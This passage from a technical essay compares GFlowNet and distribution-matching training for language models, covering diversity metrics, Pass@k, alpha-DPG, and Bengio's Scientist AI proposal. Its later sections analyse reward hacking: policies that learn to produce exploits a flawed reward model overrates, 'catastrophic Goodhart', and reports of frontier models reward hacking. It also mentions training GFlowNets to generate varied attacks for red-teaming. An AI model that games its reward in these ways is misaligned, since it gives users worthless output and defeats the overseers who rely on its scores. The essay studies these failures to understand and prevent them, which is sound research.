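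Random variation in the judging is unlikely to explain these differences. Liu and colleagues report a variance of about 0.53 and describe the 2.7-point gap between GFlowRL and the baselines as five times that variance. The right comparison is with the standard deviation, about 0.73, and the gap is still more than three times as large.

The score may not measure useful variety, because the judge scores every attempt, right or wrong. On AIME, fewer than a quarter of FlowRL's attempts were correct even with the 32-billion-parameter model, so most of the text being compared led to wrong answers. A policy that fails in many different ways can receive a 5. Karouzos and colleagues avoided this problem in their study of Olmo 3 by measuring diversity only among correct responses.

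The judge's instructions to detect "even SUBTLE differences in methodology" may also inflate the scores. Two solutions that solve the same equations in a different order might then count as different strategies. The judge also has to compare a lot of text, because 16 responses of 8,192 tokens each would total about 131,000 tokens. Neither paper checks the scores against human judgements.

Zhu and colleagues add an example from AIME in which the solver must find the smallest sphere that can hold any box with surface area 54 and volume 23. The GRPO-trained model applied the same inequality three times, kept returning to earlier steps and failed. The FlowRL-trained model assumed that two sides were equal, derived the cubic equation a³ − 27a + 46 = 0, found a root and reached the correct answer. Each model contributed one response, so the example concerns repetition within a solution, and a policy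 that avoids such loops could still write nearly the same solution 16 times.

Variety would be especially valuable in the red-teaming task. GFlowRL's average success rate was 82.5% on one benchmark and 79.5% on another. SEMA, the best earlier method in the comparison, achieved 80.1% and 75.0%. Liu and colleagues did not report how varied the attacks were.

### Does a second attempt help more?

Pass@k tests variety without a judge, because over several attempts a policy that tries different methods is more likely to find a correct one than a policy that repeats the same wrong method. On LiveCodeBench, which has 279 problems, FlowRL's Pass@16 was 56.3% (157 problems solved) and PPO's was 54.5% (152 solved).

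Those five extra problems do not seem to come from variety. The difference between Avg@16 and Pass@16 measures how much a policy gains from 16 attempts instead of one. This gain was 18.8 points for FlowRL, 19.4 for both PPO and GFlowRL, and 19.6 for GRPO. FlowRL and GFlowRL were more accurate on a single attempt, but they gained no more from extra attempts than the reward-maximising methods did.

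The judge scored mathematics responses and Pass@16 measured programming performance, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Pass@16 on the same AIME responses would have been a better test, but neither paper reports it. Sixteen attempts are also few, because differences between methods often become clear only with dozens or hundreds of attempts, when rare solutions are reasonably likely to appear.

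*Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) reports Pass@k on computer-checked proofs for k up to 256. GRPO was far ahead of the untrained model with one attempt, but the untrained model overtook it at 16 attempts. With enough attempts, an untrained model can therefore be the best choice, even though most of its answers are wrong. The FlowRL and GFlowRL papers don't include such curves, so it is unclear whether either method would keep its lead over the untrained model as the number of attempts grows.

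### Entropy bonuses and training for Pass@k

The simplest alternative to GFlowNets for keeping a policy's responses varied is to add an entropy bonus to the reward. Some versions apply the bonus to the whole response, while others reward uncertainty at individual tokens. Zhu and colleagues argue that the bonus is too weak to affect reward maximisation over thousands of tokens.

*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* includes a test of one such method, Entropy-Adv, with five mathematics benchmarks. The table gives Pass@k in per cent for Qwen2.5-Math with 7 billion parameters:

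| Method | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 32 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.7 | 49.2 | 52.2 | 58.7 | 69.3 |
| Entropy-Adv | 38.4 | 48.3 | 52.3 | 60.2 | 70.9 |

The entropy method scored 2.3 points lower with one attempt, the same with eight and 1.6 points higher with 256. It evidently had a small effect on long reasoning.

Another approach is to train directly for Pass@k. Ordinary training raises p, the probability that one attempt at a problem is correct. Over k independent attempts,

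Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The derivative of Pass@k with respect to p is k · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, and Pass@k training multiplies the ordinary update by this factor. With k = 8, the factor is about 7.5 for a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one that it solves half the time. Training therefore gives more weight to hard problems and little weight to those that several attempts would solve anyway.

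Pass@k training does not directly encourage different solutions to the same problem. Its objective depends only on the total probability of a correct answer, so a policy can still favour one correct method over all others. The benefit is that the model learns to solve more problems and keeps its rare successes on hard problems instead of losing them to become more reliable on easy ones. In the proof experiment by Kruszewski and colleagues, Pass@k training increased the number of problems the model could solve in 256 attempts but left its accuracy on one attempt largely unchanged.

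### Matching the distribution with another divergence

Distribution matching for language models is older than its GFlowNet version. In 2020, Khalifa and colleagues trained language models to approximate an explicit target distribution by minimising forward KL. In 2023, Go and colleagues extended the method to a whole family of divergences. Kruszewski and colleagues applied it to problems with a verifier, where the target is

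target(y) = π_ref(y|x) · v(x,y) / Z(x)

and v is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. This is the limit of the usual reward-tilted target as β grows, with no probability left for wrong answers. Z is now simply the share of attempts that the reference model gets right. On the hard problem from earlier sections, Z is 0.01, so the target makes every correct solution 100 times as likely.

Their method, α-DPG, lets a developer choose how strongly training should favour neglected solutions. It draws responses from the current policy and gives each one the signal

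(target / π)^(1−α) − 1

with an upper limit of 10. It then subtracts the average signal of the other responses to the same problem, so that better-than-average responses become more likely. At α = 0 the method minimises forward KL, and as α approaches 1 it approaches reverse KL.

The earlier case of two equally good solution methods illustrates the effect of α. The target gives methods A and B 50% each, but the policy uses B only once in a thousand attempts. The signals before subtracting the average are:

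| α | Method A | Method B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | 10 (499 without the limit) | −1 |
| 0.25 | −0.41 | 10 (105 without the limit) | −1 |
| 0.999 | −0.001 | 0.006 | −1 |

When α is close to 1, the signal separates right from wrong but barely distinguishes common solutions from rare ones, so training behaves much like ordinary reward maximisation. At low α, the signal is far stronger for a rare correct solution than for a common one. But the policy can learn from B only when it produces it, and a signal of 499 that arrives once in a thousand attempts makes training very noisy. Kruszewski and colleagues found that training was unstable at low α without the limit. The limit makes training more stable but removes much of the correction that forward KL would make.

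They tested the method on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. They started with the supervised fine-tuned version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, which has 7 billion parameters, trained it on about 10,000 solvable problems, and tested it on another 200. With α = 0.25, the model solved more problems in 256 attempts than models trained with any other method, and its single-attempt accuracy was still well above the starting model's. With α of 0.995 or more, it matched the single-attempt accuracy of reward-maximising methods and usually solved more problems than they did in 256 attempts.

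Training with GRPO, or with α-DPG at α = 0.999, made many medium and hard problems easy for the model, but it could no longer solve some others that it had occasionally solved before training. With α-DPG at α = 0.25, fewer problems became easier, and only three became unsolvable. On one problem, the GRPO-trained model wrote the same proof 16 times. To measure variety, Kruszewski and colleagues counted the proof commands and earlier theorems that each model used. Models with more varied proofs tended to solve more problems in 256 attempts but fewer in a single attempt.

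GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.1 is the most informative baseline, because it corresponds to β = 10 and so has nearly the same target as α-DPG. It also lost only three problems, so a model trained with an ordinary KL penalty could still solve most of the hard problems, although α-DPG with α = 0.25 did better at 256 attempts. The main GRPO baseline had no KL penalty, so it differs from α-DPG in both target and divergence. A GFlowNet with β = 10 would have the same target as GRPO with the penalty, but the experiment did not include one.

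Kruszewski and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to reverse KL, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the target. Both can be right, because a verifier that gives every correct proof the same reward avoids the small reward differences that worried GX-Chen and colleagues. Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they have not determined why the divergence matters. Changing the divergence could alter the path training takes or the best policy available to a network that cannot represent the target exactly. They suggest starting with a low α and raising it during training. If the final policy kept more variety than one trained at a high α throughout, that would show that the training path matters.

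The method has been tested on only one kind of task and one base model. It is still a strong rival to GFlowNets, because its target is just as explicit and it has results with hundreds of attempts.

### What variety costs, and who gains from it

More variety often lowers the accuracy of a single answer, as it did for the entropy method and for α-DPG at low α, but it can raise the chance that at least one of several answers is correct. For example, one policy might always solve the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each problem 40% of the time. The first policy is right in 50% of single attempts and the second in 40%. With eight attempts per problem, the first policy still solves only one of the two problems, but the second has a 98% chance of solving each problem at least once.

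The exchange isn't inevitable. *F-GRPO* (2026), which changes GRPO to protect rare correct solutions, tested a small Qwen3 model on logic puzzles like those in its training data and on six other benchmarks. The figures are Pass@1 and Pass@256 in per cent, with F-GRPO and F-DAPO at their strongest reported setting:

| Method | Puzzles, Pass@1 | Puzzles, Pass@256 | Other tests, Pass@1 | Other tests, Pass@256 |
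|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 40.1 | 74.8 | 31.7 | 60.6 |
| F-GRPO | 37.6 | 77.3 | 36.0 | 64.9 |
| DAPO | 57.1 | 86.3 | 38.7 | 67.1 |
| F-DAPO | 58.6 | 87.2 | 39.1 | 69.4 |

On the puzzles, F-GRPO lost 2.5 points with one attempt and gained 2.5 with 256 attempts. On the other benchmarks, it improved both scores. The same change to DAPO, a stronger variant of GRPO, improved every score, though by smaller amounts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that rewriting the training questions produced average Pass@32 gains over GRPO of 4.1 to 6.4% on competition mathematics across four small models. These results make plain GRPO a weak baseline for a method meant to preserve variety. Comparing FlowRL and GFlowRL with other methods designed for this purpose would be a harder test, but their main comparisons are with PPO, GRPO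 and REINFORCE++.

Whether a user benefits depends on how they choose among the answers. Someone who asks once and cannot check the reply needs the highest single-answer accuracy. If the user can run unit tests or a proof checker, failures can be discarded automatically, so one correct answer among many attempts is enough. Even then, the benefit has to justify the extra computation. With the entropy method, the advantage over GRPO began at about eight attempts and was only 1.6 points at 256 attempts.

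Variety among wrong answers can also help when the user takes a majority vote. If 40% of the responses are correct and the other 60% all give the same wrong answer, the wrong answer wins. If the errors are split evenly among six different answers, each gets 10% and the correct answer wins. A diversity score from a judge that counts varied errors is therefore relevant to voting, but not to the number of correct solutions a model can find.

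Requests for stories, ideas or designs have no single correct answer, and variety can be valuable in itself. Neither FlowRL nor GFlowRL was tested on such requests, so their results don't show whether either method would make a model's responses to them more varied.

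## Does matching a distribution protect against a wrong reward?

A reward model only approximates what people want, so training can produce outputs that score highly but that nobody wanted, a problem called reward hacking. Hu and colleagues hoped that diverse sampling could help prevent it. They noted that mode collapse does more harm when the target is wrong, because the few modes a policy still samples may be mistakes. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) goes further and claims that sampling varied chains of reasoning from a posterior will "inherently prevent reward hacking".

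Matching a distribution can give some protection against a wrong reward, since a proportional sampler always leaves some probability for answers other than the top-scoring one. But it still favours high-scoring responses, including those whose scores are wrongly high. The amount of protection depends on β and on the reference model.

### An exploit worth two points

Suppose the reference model writes ordinary answers 89.9% of the time, good answers 10% of the time, and exploits 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores ordinary answers 0 and good answers 1. It wrongly scores exploits 2, although they are worthless to the user. The reward-tilted target then has these shares:

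| β | Ordinary, % | Good, % | Exploits, % | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 76.3 | 23.1 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 3.4 | 18.7 | 62.5 | 18.7 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.4 | 39.3 | 58.3 | 1.56 |
| 15 | under 0.001 | 0.003 | 99.997 | 2.00 |

A pure maximiser would write only exploits. At β = 1 the sampler almost never writes one, but it also writes few good answers. The share of good answers peaks at β = 3.4, where almost one answer in five is an exploit. As β increases further, the average score keeps rising but the share of good answers falls.

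Exploits overtake good answers when β exceeds

log [ π_ref(good) / π_ref(exploit) ] / [ r(exploit) − r(good) ]

which is log 100, or about 4.6, in this example. If the reference model wrote exploits only once in a million answers, the threshold would be 11.5, and exploits would make up just 0.14% of the target at β = 5. If the reward model scored exploits 4 instead of 2, the threshold would drop to 1.5. A modest β and a reference model that rarely produces exploits therefore provide the protection. RLHF with a KL penalty has the same optimum at the same β, so it offers the same protection.

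FlowRL sets β to 15, and dividing by response length makes the effective value far higher. A high β matters less than in the table when the reward comes from a verifier that gives only 0 or 1. An exploit that fools the verifier scores 1, the same as a correct answer, so the target distribution keeps the reference model's ratio of 100 correct answers to one exploit at every β. Pure reward maximisation does not constrain that ratio. Distribution matching therefore helps here, but so does a KL penalty, and neither helps if the reference model already produces the exploit more often than correct answers.

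Training may also stop before the policy reaches the target. A group of eight responses from the reference model contains an exploit less than 1% of the time, so on-policy training could run for a while without finding one. With a replay buffer that favours high scores, the first exploit found would be stored and the policy would train on it repeatedly. The better exploration that makes GFlowNets attractive could therefore lead the policy to a bad target sooner.

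### Variety helps when someone can check the outputs

At β = 5, eight samples from the target distribution in the table include at least one good answer 98% of the time, while eight samples from a maximiser include none. The good answer helps only if someone can identify it without the reward model, because choosing the highest-scoring of the eight samples would select an exploit 99.9% of the time.

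In drug design, researchers can use laboratory tests to select from the sampled candidates. A diverse sampler also suits safety testing, since testers want to know about many kinds of failure and can examine what they find. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) used GFlowNet training to find varied failures and to improve safety tuning. Later work extended this approach, according to *GFlowPO* (2026). Someone who asks an assistant one question and can't check the reply doesn't benefit from diversity in this way.

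### Over-optimisation and the limits of a KL penalty

In the table, the score rises while quality first improves and then falls. This pattern is called over-optimisation, a term Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced for reward models in 2022. According to the summary of their results in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024), performance on the true objective began to decline once RLHF had moved the policy too far from its starting point in KL divergence. Over-optimisation is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

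The problem extends beyond early reward models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a 2024 study of over-optimisation in direct alignment algorithms, the family that includes DPO. It also cites *Recent frontier models are reward hacking*, a June 2025 report by METR, which evaluates AI models.

Kwa and colleagues found that whether a KL penalty can protect against a wrong reward depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors on the reference model's responses. They write the reward as r = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the reward model's error. If X is light-tailed, the probability of an error larger than t eventually falls at least as fast as an exponential, while if X is heavy-tailed, it falls more slowly than any exponential.

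With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can gain an enormous average reward at almost no KL cost. It behaves like the reference model nearly all the time, but occasionally produces a response with an extreme score. Suppose the policy gives responses that score above t a probability of 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to the average reward. The KL cost depends on how rare such responses were to begin with:

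| Score t | How often the policy exceeds it | KL cost if the original probability is 1/t³ | KL cost if it is e^−t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case (the third column), the penalty shrinks towards zero as the scores become more extreme, while in the light-tailed case it stays near 10. Kwa and colleagues prove the general result and call the outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", because the policy can get an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model it started from.

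Switching to a GFlowNet with the usual weight does not help. When rewards are heavy-tailed, the normalising constant Z, which is the average of exp(βr) over the reference model's responses, is infinite for every positive β, so the reward-tilted target does not exist. Real responses have a maximum length, which keeps Z finite, but a few extreme reward errors could still dominate it.

A different weight can avoid the problem. If all rewards are at least 1 and the probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, the weight π_ref · r raises the probability of a score above 1,000 only from one in a billion to one in a million. RLHF can do the same, since using log r as the reward with β = 1 gives the same target. Kwa and colleagues point out that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the catastrophe. But limiting the reward can introduce its own error. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards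 has no incentive to account for very large gains or losses.

They tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to see which case applies in practice. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model were roughly bell-shaped, which indicates light tails. Its scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for token sequences that would receive extreme scores. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 and the KL divergence by more than 13, which makes it a very poor exploit. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts, and other reward models may have heavier tails.

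Light-tailed errors are not enough either. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the KL penalty makes the optimal policy better without limit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw quality decline instead. According to Kwa and colleagues, this is probably because the errors are not independent of quality, and optimisation finds features that the reward model scores highly but people do not like. The errors in the example with exploits also depend on quality, since they occur only on worthless answers. No score in that example exceeds 2, so the tails are as light as possible, but a high β still selects those answers.

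### No direct test so far

No published experiment appears to have used the same flawed reward to compare reward hacking under a GFlowNet objective and under reward maximisation, though several results come close.

In Hu and colleagues' arithmetic task, PPO apparently exploited a flaw in the reward, while the GFlowNet solved most of the problems. But the GFlowNet had help from worked solutions, so the experiment doesn't show that its objective protected against the flaw.

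Liu and colleagues used their red-teaming task partly to check whether GFlowRL stays stable when the reward is much noisier than in mathematics or programming. Noise is a different problem from a wrong reward, because random errors average out over many samples. If a reward model consistently overrates one kind of answer, training on more samples only teaches the policy to produce that kind of answer.

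*GFlowPO*, which trains a GFlowNet to write prompts for another language model, started with a poor reward. It scored each prompt by the probability that the other model, given that prompt, assigned to the correct training answers. On most tasks, this reward correlated only weakly with accuracy on the test questions, so *GFlowPO* replaced it with the number of training questions answered correctly. The paper does not suggest that sampling prompts in proportion to the original reward would have been enough.

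*Reward Score Matching* (2026) tested image generators on rewards that were not used in training. The models learned to score well on GenEval, which uses an object detector to test whether an image matches its description. A separate measure of how well images matched their text also improved. A measure that includes aesthetic preferences fell slightly late in training, perhaps because GenEval favours simple images that a detector can easily recognise. The study found no more reward hacking than in the baselines, so it offers no evidence of added protection. Its models were also not language models trained as GFlowNets.

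### Scores do not record who disagrees

A reward can also be wrong because it gives one score to an answer about which people disagree. It is tempting to think that a proportional sampler would reproduce the range of opinion. In one special case it does. Reward models usually learn from pairwise choices, with the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ set to

1 / ( 1 + exp[ r(y₂) − r(y₁) ] )

If 70% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the difference in reward is log(7/3), or about 0.85. With β = 1 and a reference model that assigns both answers equal probability, the target probabilities are 70% for A and 30% for B.

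The match disappears when either condition changes. At β = 5, A's share rises to 98.6%. If the reference model produces A nine times as often as B, A's share is 95% even at β = 1. The reference model's probabilities come from its training text and earlier fine-tuning, which need not reflect the opinions of the people who compared the answers.

With three answers, matching the distribution can fail even under ideal conditions. Suppose half of the raters prefer A to C and C to B, while the other half prefer B to C and C to A. Every pair of answers then splits the raters evenly, so all three get the same reward. The sampler produces C a third of the time, although C is nobody's first choice. The rewards would also be identical if every rater were indifferent among the answers. The scores therefore don't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one, and no sampling method can recover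 that difference from them.

For questions of fact, reproducing the spread of people's opinions would be the wrong goal. If 30% of people believe a false claim, an assistant should not assert it in 30% of its answers. It could report that some people believe the claim and give its own estimate of how likely it is to be true.

### Scientist AI

That distinction is central to Scientist AI, a research plan that Yoshua Bengio and others set out in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that reward maximisation encourages AI systems to exploit flaws in their goals, and that more capable systems will do so more effectively. They propose a system that explains data and estimates probabilities without pursuing goals in the world, and suggest GFlowNets as one method for training it.

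In the 2025 plan, a *world model* proposes theories that explain the available data, and an *inference machine* uses them to answer questions. The world model should sample each theory with its posterior probability:

P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−length) · P(data | theory)

Here length is the number of bits needed to state the theory, so each extra bit halves the theory's prior probability. The right-hand side can serve as the weight R in trajectory balance, as long as each theory assigns a probability to the data.

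Suppose two theories fit the data equally well, but the second takes three more bits to state, so their posterior probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. The first predicts that a proposed action is harmless, and the second gives it a 90% chance of causing harm. Averaging the predictions puts the risk at 10%. A guardrail that blocks actions with more than a 5% risk would block this one, but if it used only the more probable theory, it would estimate the risk at zero and allow the action.

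Sampling in proportion to the weight has a clearer justification here than in RLHF, because the rules of probability determine the weight and require β to be 1. Raising both weights to the fifth power would reduce the estimated risk from 10% to about 0.003%. The sharp targets that suit mathematics problems would therefore remove the uncertainty that the plan is meant to keep.

The same averaging applies to ambiguous instructions. The system would consider several plausible interpretations of a safety rule, and a guardrail could reject an action that is dangerous under any sufficiently plausible one. The protection comes from estimating the risk and refusing to act when it is too high, which varied outputs alone would not provide. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* also says that some entropy-regularised versions of ordinary training objectives encourage a model to cover all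 plausible hypotheses, so the argument does not depend on a GFlowNet.

Tristan Deleu's thesis *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) is a small-scale precedent. It uses GFlowNets to sample the structures of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on one another. Several diagrams can fit the same data, and the posterior assigns probability to each of them. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, such methods have so far worked only with short theories in particular domains and with networks much smaller than those of frontier AI systems.

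Missing modes would also be more dangerous here than in text generation. If the sampler never finds the theory that predicts harm, the averaged prediction will be wrong but have high confidence. The 2025 plan compares the search to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. It suggests giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, which would keep it from overlooking known ideas but could not guarantee that it finds new ones.

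*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version of the proposal. Its main component, the Predictor, estimates the probability that a statement is true. A second component, the Explainer, generates a few unobserved statements that might be relevant to the question, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor assesses these statements, and the system can average its answer over several sets of them. The Explainer is similar to the GFlowNet that Hu and colleagues trained to write chains of thought, but the Explainer does not determine what is true.

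The training data would mark most text as a report that someone made a claim, separate from the claim itself, so "the author wrote that X" can be certain even when X is doubtful. No training signal may depend on the effects of releasing an answer, so the Predictor is not rewarded for pleasing a user. The training objective must reach its minimum only at the posterior, just as trajectory balance reaches its minimum only at its own target distribution.

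Bengio and colleagues define a failure of caution as a case in which the Predictor rates a statement as nearly certain but the true posterior does not. At one setting, for example, the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 95% when its posterior probability is below 90%. They prove that such failures become rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that the Predictor converges to the posterior on the questions it will face. It is hard to say whether a large neural network would do so in practice.

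They also derive an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any one level of training loss before training, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that share. They argue that both quantities should be small but do not measure either for a real system. The bound concerns harm as judged by the posterior, so it does not cover hazards that the data do not reveal. It also does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the Predictor.

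So far, Scientist AI is mainly a design supported by a formal argument. The 2026 paper specifies what converting ordinary text into reported claims must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for doing it. LawZero, which is developing the system, says it expects Scientist AI to provide guardrails for other AI systems as the work progresses.
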